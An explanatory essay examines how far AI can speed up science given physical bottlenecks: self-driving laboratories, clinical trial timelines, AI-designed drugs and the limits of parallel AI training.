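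The sequencing company Illumina won the Arc virtual cell competition and credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of experimental data (Illumina, 2026). The top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers, according to the headline of DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). So the best simulations of an untested cell seem to rely on many tests in other cells.

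Studies disagree about whether deep learning now outperforms simple methods, partly because they use different measures. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports that a trivial linear model beat every deep model tested on one standard dataset. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method that outperformed three well-known deep models in unseen cell lines. But some newer benchmarks use measures on which the deep models do better, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

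The strongest result for simulation so far came on 1 December 2026. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained a language model on 564 million cell profiles and had it predict how each response to a perturbation differs from the average response. Across 32 tests, the model recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

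Wang and colleagues then used CellGemma to look for ways to make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. They simulated silencing genes across the whole genome and treating the cells with 15,000 compounds, then tested a shortlist in the laboratory. Some of the compounds worked, including against living cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines. The simulation replaced a large first round of screening, but the researchers still had to wait for the laboratory tests to find out which predictions were right.

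## How much have automated laboratories shortened the experimental cycle?

The compounds that CellGemma picked out still had to be tested in a laboratory, where much of the work is moving small amounts of liquid, which robots can do. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. The first such laboratory for materials research appeared less than ten years ago, and they are now common in chemistry and materials science. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that published estimates of how much these laboratories speed up research range from twofold to a thousandfold. Some of these estimates count experiments per day, some count experiments per discovery, and few measure how long anyone waited for an answer.

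### One loop, step by step

GPT-5 searched for cheaper protein-making mixtures in a robotic laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries samples from cart to cart. The samples are in plastic plates with 384 wells, each holding 20 microlitres of liquid.

A loop begins when GPT-5 designs a plate of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. A program rejects designs that the robots could not carry out, and other software turns the rest into instructions for the instruments. Staff load the ingredients. Robots fill the wells and move the plate to an incubator, where the mixtures make a protein that glows green. An instrument measures how brightly each well glows, software converts the brightness into an amount of protein, and GPT-5 uses the results to design more plates.

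| Step | Effect of automation |
|---|---|
| Designing plates and analysing results | Faster |
| Filling the wells | Faster |
| Incubating the mixtures, usually for 20 hours | No faster, but many plates can incubate at once |
| Measuring the protein | Faster |
| Preparing and loading ingredients | Little change, because staff still do it |
| Growing the bacteria that supply the cell extract | No change |

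Running plates in parallel saves a lot of time. Smith and colleagues used 480 plates in their six main rounds, and incubating them one at a time for 20 hours each would have taken 400 days.

The 20-hour incubation was partly a choice. When the usual incubator was not available, some plates spent only six hours in another one that shook them. Smith and colleagues don't report whether the mixtures ranked in the same order after the shorter incubation. If the order was the same, the laboratory could have cut the longest wait in the loop by more than two thirds without new technology.

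The bacteria's growth is harder to speed up. Staff grow a starter culture overnight, grow a larger batch in a fermenter, break the cells open and freeze the extract. This doesn't delay the loop as long as there is enough extract in the freezer. But when the team wanted a better extract halfway through the project, it had to go back and make one.

### Six rounds in six months

The best of the roughly 36,000 mixtures made the test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and raised the yield per litre by 27%. The table shows each round's size and main changes.

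| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 worked from general knowledge, with no example mixtures |
| 2 | 32 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | Better DNA and cell extract, internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and the paper that held the record |
| 5 | 62 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | A new method of selecting designs, which graded GPT-5's reasoning |

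Performance jumped in round 4, but the team changed many things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices and how much from the better extract or the paper. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against giving the AI all the credit. A useful comparison would have been a second team with the same robots, ingredients and paper, but with people or a standard algorithm choosing the mixtures.

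The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, so the first three must have taken about 40 days each. The laboratory also went from about two plates a day to about four. So the cycle became twice as fast during the project, although the usual incubation time stayed the same. If the plates ran together, incubation took less than a day of each round, so a laboratory that did everything else in a day could finish six rounds in less than two weeks.

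The first round was also the largest, whereas batch designs for comparing treatments start small. Identical mixtures on the same plate initially gave results that varied by more than 40%, and the team had to dilute some ingredients and replace others so the robots could dispense them accurately. A few plates might have exposed this problem. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 extra ingredients, several of which ended up in the best mixtures, whereas the theory of batch designs usually assumes a fixed list of candidates.

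OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method. A manufacturer of one of the other six might need further rounds of experiments.

### Fewer experiments or less time?

The standard measure of how well an algorithm chooses experiments is the acceleration factor, here a ratio of numbers of experiments:

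$$\text{acceleration factor} = \frac{\text{experiments the reference method needs}}{\text{experiments the algorithm needs}}$$

An acceleration factor compares how many experiments a self-driving laboratory and a simpler method, often random guessing, need to reach the same result, such as a certain strength or yield. Adesiji and colleagues collected 33 of these factors from published studies. The median was 6 and the range was 1.3 to 100. Factors tended to be higher when there were more settings to adjust, probably because random guessing does badly when there are many possible combinations.

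Only seven of the 33 come from running both methods on physical samples. Most of the others come from replaying old data, where the algorithm chooses among experiments that somebody has already run. The factor of 100 is one of these. In a simulation based on experiments with thin metal films, an algorithm needed 100 samples to match what random search achieved with 10,000.

Random search is also the most common baseline, and it is a weak one because chemists don't choose experiments at random. When human experts looked for the best temperature for a synthesis, they needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten, a factor of only about 1.3. That problem had only one setting to adjust, which suits people. In a harder test, 50 chemists and an algorithm tried to improve the yield of a reaction by searching across ten dimensions. The chemists were ahead after five experiments, but by the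 fifteenth the algorithm had overtaken them on average. The algorithm found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them.

The acceleration factor also depends on the choice of target. One laboratory searched for tough 3D-printed structures and compared its algorithm with a grid of 600 designs. The factor was 18 when the target was the highest toughness on the grid, and 56 when it was the highest toughness the algorithm had found within a time limit.

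None of these factors measures time, and an algorithm that needs fewer experiments can take longer. Random search doesn't use earlier results, so a laboratory with enough equipment can run all the experiments at once, while an algorithm has to wait for each batch before choosing the next. If each test takes 20 hours, a random search that needs 600 samples would finish in 20 hours with enough equipment, while an algorithm that needs 100 samples, in ten batches of ten, would take 200 hours.

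| Samples the laboratory can run at once | Random search | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 days | 8.3 days |
| 60 | 8.3 days | 8.3 days |
| 600 | 20 hours | 8.3 days |

The acceleration factor is 6 in every row. With the least equipment, the algorithm is also six times faster, but with the most equipment it is ten times slower. It could use larger batches, but it would choose each sample with less information and would probably need more than 100 samples. Even where it saves no time, it uses a sixth of the materials. This matters because, according to Smith and colleagues, ingredients and disposable supplies cost an automated laboratory more than staff do.

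### Measuring before a reaction settles

Engineers at North Carolina State University found a way to get more information from each hour of running time. Their laboratory makes quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals, by pumping ingredients through a thin tube. Such laboratories usually keep the flow constant and wait for it to settle before measuring. Milad Abolhasani, who led the work, says in AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* that a ten-minute reaction can mean waiting 20 to 30 minutes for one measurement.

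The new system changes and measures the mixture continuously. Labcompare's *Study* reports one reading every half second, or 2,400 readings in 20 minutes. Neighbouring readings come from almost the same mixture, so they provide far less information than 2,400 separate experiments would. NC State (2025) reports at least ten times as much data in the same period.

This is mostly a gain in throughput. Each drop of liquid still reacts for ten minutes, although the laboratory no longer has to wait another ten or twenty minutes for the flow to settle. The extra data can also reduce the number of rounds of experiments. After training on the data, the system identified the best materials at the first attempt.

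The method suits fast reactions in liquids that an instrument can measure through the wall of a tube. It wouldn't help much with a powder that has to bake in a furnace or a culture that has to grow.

### Berkeley's A-Lab

At A-Lab, part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software identifies the products and suggests new recipes when a synthesis fails. Berkeley Lab says A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person.

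The claim that A-Lab has 50 to 100 times a person's output is also about throughput, since the reactions in the furnace take just as long. The figure probably describes the equipment's capacity rather than its usual output. In the 17-day run that made it famous, A-Lab tried about 350 recipes, or roughly 21 a day. That would be 50 to 100 times a person's output only if a person made one sample every two to five days.

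In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, the A-Lab team reported making 41 of the 58 new compounds it had attempted. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. They argued that the software had misread some patterns, and that many of the products were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. *Nature* published a correction to the paper in 2026.

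A person who makes one sample every few days has time to study each X-ray pattern. An automated laboratory makes samples much faster than people can check them, so a mistake in its software can affect hundreds of results before anyone notices. If the software also uses those results to choose the next recipes, the laboratory may have to repeat several rounds of experiments.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

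Few scientists have a self-driving laboratory, but many now use AI for the rest of their work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

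The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). The figures are also the scientists' own impressions. A bottleneck that has moved downstream has not necessarily reached laboratory experiments. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists said physical experiments or data collection held them back. The share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

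If AI can generate hypotheses with almost no effort, the backlog of untested ones will grow even in a laboratory that tests twice as many as before. How much the backlog matters depends on how good the hypotheses are, and Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not examined their quality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that scientists are unlikely to test an AI-generated hypothesis without a good reason to expect a finding. A laboratory with a thousand untested ideas may therefore benefit more from a better way of ranking them than from another robot.

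Of the scientists who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that saved time checking its output. This proportion of scientists is highest in the health and life sciences, where checking can involve a laboratory test.

### Why mathematics moved faster

Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for anything physical. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four.

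DeBardeleben's example is the search for the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are only a few steps apart. An online table lists the record for 126 versions of this problem. By 7 October 2026, people had broken records 192 times that year, in 80 of the versions. DeBardeleben cautions that the older history is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was responsible. But a computer can check a proposed network exactly, and the program searching for a better one can use the result immediately.

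According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) used a model of research with a fixed budget to estimate how much output would rise if AI did everything except the physical work. Output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. With today's AI, it would rise about twofold in computing and 1.4-fold in chemistry.

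If physical work takes 40% of a project's time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the project goes 2.5 times as fast. The estimate of three to four times is higher, probably because laboratories in the model can spend what they save on more physical work, as in Jones's calculations.

Besides the physical wait, the fields differ in how consistent their results are and how much a failure wastes. A proof checker gives the same answer every time, while the GPT-5 project had to make four copies of every mixture because the measurements varied. A failed proof wastes only computing time, but when GPT-5 made a unit-conversion error, the laboratory filled a whole plate with nothing but sugars and then had to incubate and measure it.

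Exact checks also make it easier to train AI on mathematics, because a model can attempt a huge number of problems and have each answer checked immediately. Smith and colleagues believe the almost 150,000 measurements their laboratory produced are enough to train a model in a similar way. But the measurements took six months and cover only one kind of reaction.

Mathematicians can also choose which problems they solve. OpenAI could publish results on whichever of its 4,000 open problems the model solved, but a company that needs a treatment for one disease can't succeed by switching to an easier one. Part of the contrast may also come from how results are counted, since mathematics has lists of well-known open problems and a clear standard for solving them, and biology has nothing quite comparable.

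Mathematics also has a bottleneck. AI now produces candidate proofs so quickly that, according to DeBardeleben, the slow part is putting them into a form a computer can check, reviewing them and working out how they fit with what mathematicians already know. AI can help with all of this because none of it requires new measurements.

Laboratory science could become more like mathematics in fields where samples and procedures are easy to standardise. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that robots can so far handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that experiments involving animals are much harder to automate.

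## How far can trials in humans be shortened?

A treatment that works in cells or animals often fails in people, so its developers have to test it on volunteers, usually in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises these phases using figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients and can last two years. Phase 3 compares the treatment with an alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. In 2020 two COVID-19 vaccines got through all three phases in less than a year.

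### Moderna's eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact, and the FDA authorised it on 18 December. The table breaks down the 342 days from the sequence's publication to the vaccine's authorisation.

| Stage | Finished | Days |
|---|---|---|
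| Designing the vaccine | 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch | 7 February | 25 |
| Checking the batch and shipping it | 24 February | 17 |
| Preparing for the first injection | 16 March | 21 |
| Small trials, until the large one began | 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, until the first analysis | 7 November | 103 |
| Analysing the data and applying for authorisation | 30 November | 23 |
| FDA review | 18 December | 18 |

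Designing the vaccine took less than 1% of the time. If an AI system had designed it instantly, it would have been ready on 16 December instead of 18 December.

The design was quick because researchers had done most of the work in advance. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making a viral protein, so a company can adapt it to a new virus by changing those instructions. Flagship Pioneering's *Moderna timeline* shows that by 2019 Moderna had tested mRNA vaccines in people against pandemic influenza and cytomegalovirus. Research on MERS, a related coronavirus, had also shown how to hold the spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. Scientists have no comparable earlier work to build on for HIV, and they still have no vaccine after four decades.

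Moderna also overlapped stages that companies normally run in sequence. *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020), a Moderna slide presentation from May, shows that on 27 April, six weeks after the first injection, the company applied to begin phase 2. Four days later it signed a manufacturing agreement with the Swiss company Lonza, aiming to make up to a billion doses a year. Nobody yet knew whether the vaccine worked or what the dose would be. That figure was based on 50 micrograms per dose, but Moderna settled on 100, so the same quantity of vaccine would make half as many doses.

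The US government took on much of the financial risk, with an award of up to $483 million in April. In return, it had received 17.8 million doses by the end of 2020, less than two weeks after authorisation, according to Moderna's testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021).

### Why a larger trial ends sooner

Moderna's phase 3 trial had about 30,000 participants, ten times the usual maximum. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo. Moderna planned to do the final analysis once 151 participants had caught COVID-19, however long that took.

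Suppose a trial has N participants, and each has a probability λ (lambda) of falling ill per year. Together they produce about Nλ cases a year, so the expected wait for E cases is

$$\text{expected wait} \approx \frac{E}{N\lambda}$$

The trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which used the same technology, counted 170 cases among about 35,000 people. Eight were in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of 95%. Across both groups, people fell ill at a rate of about 3.8% a year. At that rate, the expected wait for 170 cases is 170/(35,000 × 0.038) = 0.128 years, or about 47 days.

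Cases were counted only from 28 days after the first dose, because participants received the second dose after 21 days and their immune systems needed another week to respond. The table shows how long trials of different sizes would take if everyone received the first dose on the same day and the infection rate stayed constant.

| Participants | Waiting for 170 cases | Total from first injection |
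|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 464 days | 492 days |
| 35,000 | 46 days | 74 days |
| 350,000 | 5 days | 33 days |

The first tenfold increase in participants saves more than a year, and the second saves another 41 days. The total can't fall below 28 days, however many participants there are. The real trial took 110 days from its first participant to mid-November, largely because recruitment was spread over several months.

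A higher infection rate shortens the wait as much as extra participants do. The FDA (2020) reports that 82% of participants in Moderna's vaccine trial had jobs that put them at risk of infection, and a quarter were healthcare workers. The epidemic was also growing. The trial had 95 cases by 7 November and 196 by 21 November, although part of the increase came from participants who had only recently become eligible to count.

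A trial needs fewer cases to show that a vaccine works if the vaccine is more effective. Moderna had to show that its vaccine prevented more than 30% of cases. If the true figure were exactly 30%, each case would have a 59% chance of being in the placebo group, and the chance that the first seven would all be in that group would be about 2.4%, just under the usual threshold of 2.5%. So seven cases could be enough for a perfect vaccine, though a regulator would want more. For a vaccine that prevents half of all cases, 150 would give only about an even chance of passing. If AI systems design more effective treatments, some trials will be shorter even though people fall ill at the same rate.

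### What more participants cannot speed up

The FDA also wanted half the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after their second dose. It reasoned that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and that two months was the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last.

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine's two doses were given 21 days apart, so two months of follow-up after the second dose takes until about 82 days after the first. This is longer than the 74 days in the table, so at that infection rate a trial with more than about 30,000 people would not have finished any sooner. Moderna's cases also came in faster than its safety data. When Moderna applied on 30 November, its participants had a median of seven weeks' follow-up, and it sent the two-month data a week later.

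Extra participants help to find rare side effects. With about 19,000 people in each group, the Pfizer-BioNTech trial had an 83% chance of detecting at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. But adding people doesn't make a side effect that takes years to develop appear sooner, or show how long protection lasts. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* reported a gradual decline in efficacy that two months of follow-up could not have shown.

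If a treatment's effect can't show up until a time L has passed, the formula becomes

$$\text{expected wait} \approx L + \frac{E}{N\lambda}$$

Adding participants reduces only the second term. For the vaccines, L was a few weeks. For a drug that people take in middle age to prevent dementia, it could be ten years or more. Adding participants doesn't make late harms appear sooner either. Following a million people for one year gives as many person-years of data as following 100,000 people for ten, but only the longer study could reveal a cancer that takes eight years to develop.

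Researchers can reduce L by recruiting people who are closer to the outcome. The main trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab enrolled about 1,800 people who already had early symptoms, and found after 18 months that the drug slowed their decline. That result doesn't show whether the drug would prevent the disease in a healthy 50-year-old.

### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as the size of a tumour instead of how long the patient lives. It replaces a long L with a shorter one. *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (Gardner, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the drug ivonescimab, given with chemotherapy, had delayed the progression of lung cancer longer than chemotherapy with Keytruda, an established drug. It was still uncertain whether ivonescimab also helped patients live longer.

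A drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die.

To validate a surrogate, researchers need to observe both the early signal and the later outcome, so the first validation can take as long as the trial the surrogate is meant to shorten. Shaywitz (2026), who worked on such measurements at the drug company Merck, recalls in *AI in Drug R&D* that a company wanted a lot of evidence before it would cancel a project because of one. Regulators want far more before they accept a surrogate in place of the outcome. Companies also have little incentive to pay for this work, because their competitors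 can use the result.

AI could save time by searching old blood samples and scans from people whose later health is known. It might find a signal that predicts dementia ten years ahead, without another ten-year wait. But a signal that predicts the disease may not change when a drug prevents it, and only drug trials can show whether it does.

Relying on antibody measurements saves time when testing later vaccines. The first Pfizer-BioNTech trial had so few cases among vaccinated people that researchers could not work out what level of antibodies was protective. As evidence accumulated, regulators became willing to rely on antibody measurements. In June 2022 the FDA asked manufacturers to update their vaccines for new variants. It authorised the new versions two months later, based on tests in mice and antibody data from a closely related version, whereas the original vaccines had taken eleven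 months.

### Challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. This raises the infection rate so much that a few dozen people can replace tens of thousands. In a British study that began in March 2021, researchers put the COVID-19 virus into the noses of 36 unvaccinated volunteers aged 18 to 29, and about half became infected. At that rate, a trial with 14 people on a placebo and 14 on a perfect vaccine would produce the seven cases from the earlier calculation.

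Deliberately infecting volunteers could have removed most of the 46-day wait for cases in the COVID-19 vaccine trials. But the two doses, the immune response and the two-month safety follow-up would have taken just as long, so under the FDA's rules it might not have sped up authorisation much. Researchers also have to make a safe supply of the virus and find a suitable dose. The British study started only after several vaccines were in use.

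Challenge trials save the most time when an infection is rare or an outbreak has died down. They are too small to detect rare side effects, and their young, healthy volunteers may respond differently from the people most at risk. In Moderna's trial, efficacy was 96% in people under 65 and 86% in older people, though the figure for older people was based on few cases. Researchers can't ethically use challenge trials for a dangerous disease that has no good treatment. If a disease takes decades to develop, infecting volunteers deliberately won't make it appear sooner.

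### AI-designed drugs in 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The table shows three of the most advanced candidates, with dates mostly from AIAIAI.FYI.

| Drug | Disease | Stage | Next result expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Decision in March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Phase 3 since January 2026 | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
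| Rentosertib | Pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) | Phase 3 since September 2026 | October 2029 |

Rentosertib best fits the label "AI-discovered drug", because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the protein to target and the molecule. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that Insilico took 18 months to get from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing, which normally takes at least five to six years. Insilico chose the candidate in early 2021, so if the phase 3 results arrive on time, testing will have taken more than eight and a half years.

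The whole project will then have taken about ten years, compared with about 14 if discovery had taken the usual time. It will have been about 1.4 times as fast, even though discovery was more than three times as fast.

Zasocitinib is a less clear case. According to IntuitionLabs, its designers began in about 2016, using physics-based simulations to design a drug for a protein that was already a known target. They identified the compound in 2020, so testing and review will have taken longer than design. Psoriasis, which it treats, can also be studied quickly. In the two main trials, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo.

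By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2 and 25 to 30% of those pass phase 3, so only about one in sixteen passes all three. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in phase 1 but may not keep that advantage. One candidate, for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early trial. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, write that AI drugs stall in phase 2 like any others, because that is where a drug first has to show that it works in patients.

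*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), which Shaywitz co-wrote, compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage of development. Better success rates in trials, especially in phase 2, helped most. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, about one in eight drugs would pass all three phases instead of one in sixteen. The trials themselves would be no shorter, but companies would waste fewer years on drugs that don't work.

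Whether AI can do this depends on why drugs fail. Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, argues that developers often target the wrong biological mechanism, and that nobody understands human disease well enough for an AI to deduce the right one from existing data. If she is right, testing sixteen molecules at once would not solve the problem, since drugs aimed at the same wrong mechanism would all fail.

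### Biological and regulatory waiting

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial treats each patient for one year but will take about three. Much of the extra time is for recruitment, and neither biology nor regulation fully explains why that takes so long. The two trials of GB-0895 need 1,572 people, and its developer, Generate Biomedicines, expects recruitment to take at least two years. Pfizer and BioNTech recruited more than 43,000 people for their Covid-19 vaccine trial in less than four months. Their task was easier because almost any adult could take part and many were eager to, but they also had 152 trial sites and plenty of money.

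AI could help identify suitable patients and prepare paperwork. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, doubts that it will help much with the bigger job of setting up hundreds of sites and enrolling patients at them.

Regulators can also work faster when they choose to. The FDA took 18 days to review Moderna's application. In September 2026 it accepted the application for zasocitinib under a faster procedure called priority review. It is expected to decide in mid-March, six months later, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

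Other rules exist because biology is slow. In Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), the pharmacologist David Siderovski describes drug development as deliberately slowed to ensure drugs are safe and effective. A government could abolish the two-month follow-up for vaccines, but that would not make side effects that take six weeks to appear show up any sooner.

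Russia took this kind of risk in August 2020, when it registered its Sputnik V vaccine after testing it on 76 people. It had an approved vaccine four months before the United States, but didn't know how well it worked until that autumn, when a large trial found an efficacy of about 92%. The German company CureVac's mRNA vaccine also had promising early results, but its large trial found an efficacy of only 48%. A government that had approved CureVac's vaccine without that trial would have given millions of people a much weaker vaccine than it expected.

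An actor willing to harm people could get some answers sooner. Moderna's volunteers needed about six weeks from the first injection to develop full immunity. A state that had then deliberately infected them could have known by early May whether the vaccine worked, six months before Moderna did. It would still have known nothing about late side effects or how long protection lasted. With a drug to prevent dementia, ignoring the rules would save much less time, because the state would have to wait years for people in the untreated group to become ill.

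## Can more chips shorten AI training runs and experiments?

A company that wants to test a better way of training AI can shorten the wait by buying more computers, whereas some medical trials have to wait for volunteers to fall ill. Being able to buy more computers matters for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI systems.

### Why training happens one step at a time

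A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a program takes a batch of text and has the model predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The program then calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the errors. It shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the errors and moves on to the next batch.

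Thousands of chips can share the work within a batch, because the calculation for one piece of text doesn't depend on the calculation for another. But the next batch has to wait for the current one to update the weights, because its gradient depends on them, so each step is a round. A company with more chips can use bigger batches, so that each step improves the model more and training takes fewer steps, but only up to a point.

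The gradient from one batch is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. With a small sample it is mostly noise, and a larger sample helps a lot. Once the estimate is nearly right, adding more text hardly changes the direction of the step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with a relation that gives these two formulas:

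$$\text{steps} = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right) \qquad \text{examples} = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

Here B is the batch size, S_min is the number of steps needed with extremely large batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with very small batches. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples processed, relative to minimum |
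|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose a company trains at the critical batch size and then buys ten times as many chips to process batches ten times as large. The number of steps falls by 45%, so training is about 1.8 times as fast, but the company processes 5.5 times as much data. Another tenfold increase would cut the remaining steps by only 8%.

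McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on many unfounded assumptions. They tested it on eight tasks, and it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for an image classifier to millions of moments of play for a program that learned the video game Dota 2. They also found that the largest useful batch grows during training. As the model improves, its remaining errors become harder to distinguish from noise, so each step needs a larger sample.

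### How batches grow with the amount of data

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule that other researchers had fitted to measurements of language models. For D tokens of training text, the critical batch in tokens is about

$$B_{\text{crit}} = 22.91 \times D^{0.47}$$

The rule gives a critical batch size of about 10 million tokens for a run on a trillion tokens and 36 million for a run on 15 trillion, although both figures extrapolate well beyond the runs in that paper, which used at most 152 billion. If a company always trains at the critical size, the number of steps grows in proportion to D^0.53. Ten times as much text then takes about 3.4 times as many steps, compared with ten times as many at a fixed batch size.

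According to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), the number of training steps needed to reach a given performance at a given batch size depends on the amount of training data but hardly changes with the size of the model.

The threshold is not sharp. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training runs on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best results were almost the same at every batch size, and the paper concludes that all the batches were below the critical size. The fitted rule puts the threshold for these runs at about 1.2 million tokens, so companies may have somewhat more room for parallel training than the rule suggests. Evidence at the largest scales is scarce, partly because the experiments needed to find the best batch size are prohibitively expensive, according to *How to Set the Batch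 Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026).

A company can also save steps by starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grows. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes a way to measure the critical size with a little extra training instead of many full runs. Using these measurements to decide when to enlarge the batches cut the number of steps for OLMo 1B, a small language model, by 43%.

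### The shortest possible step

The duration of each step also has a minimum. A language model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. After the last layer, the program works back through them all to calculate the gradient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a simplified model in which each layer requires two large multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. They allow 9 microseconds for each, to cover the time a chip needs to carry out even a small multiplication and the time it takes to exchange results with other chips. This gives

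$$\text{minimum time per step} = 4 \times \text{layers} \times 9\ \text{microseconds}$$

With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips share the work.

Real training steps take far longer than the minimum. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips for about 55 days. Most of its batches contained about 63 million tokens, so the run took roughly 240,000 steps of about 20 seconds each. V3 has 61 layers, which gives a minimum of 2.2 milliseconds per step and about nine minutes for the whole run. The run took weeks because DeepSeek had only 2,048 chips. Companies rarely publish the length of their largest runs, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use three months as a reasonable duration.

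Nobody could train V3 in nine minutes, because moving data would slow training long before latency did. When more chips share a calculation, each does less arithmetic, but the amount of data it has to exchange doesn't fall as quickly, so chips spend more of their time idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the share of each chip's capacity in use typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then make training 4.6 to 5.6 times as fast. Extra chips stop speeding up training once latency is the limit.

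They calculated that with the technology of 2024, chips would start to lose efficiency in three-month runs of more than about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time. Runs of more than about 10³¹ operations would be impossible in three months. If training runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, they would reach 10²⁸ operations around the end of 2027.

The same formulas imply that the minimum time grows with the size of the run. In the standard recipe, a run with 100 times as much computation trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. If the batch size and number of layers stay the same, it needs ten times as many steps and so takes at least ten times as long. A run a hundredth the size of the largest that can finish efficiently in three months could finish efficiently in about nine days, if the company used ten times as many chips as it would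 to do the same run in three months. More chips could therefore have shortened the largest runs of 2024 considerably.

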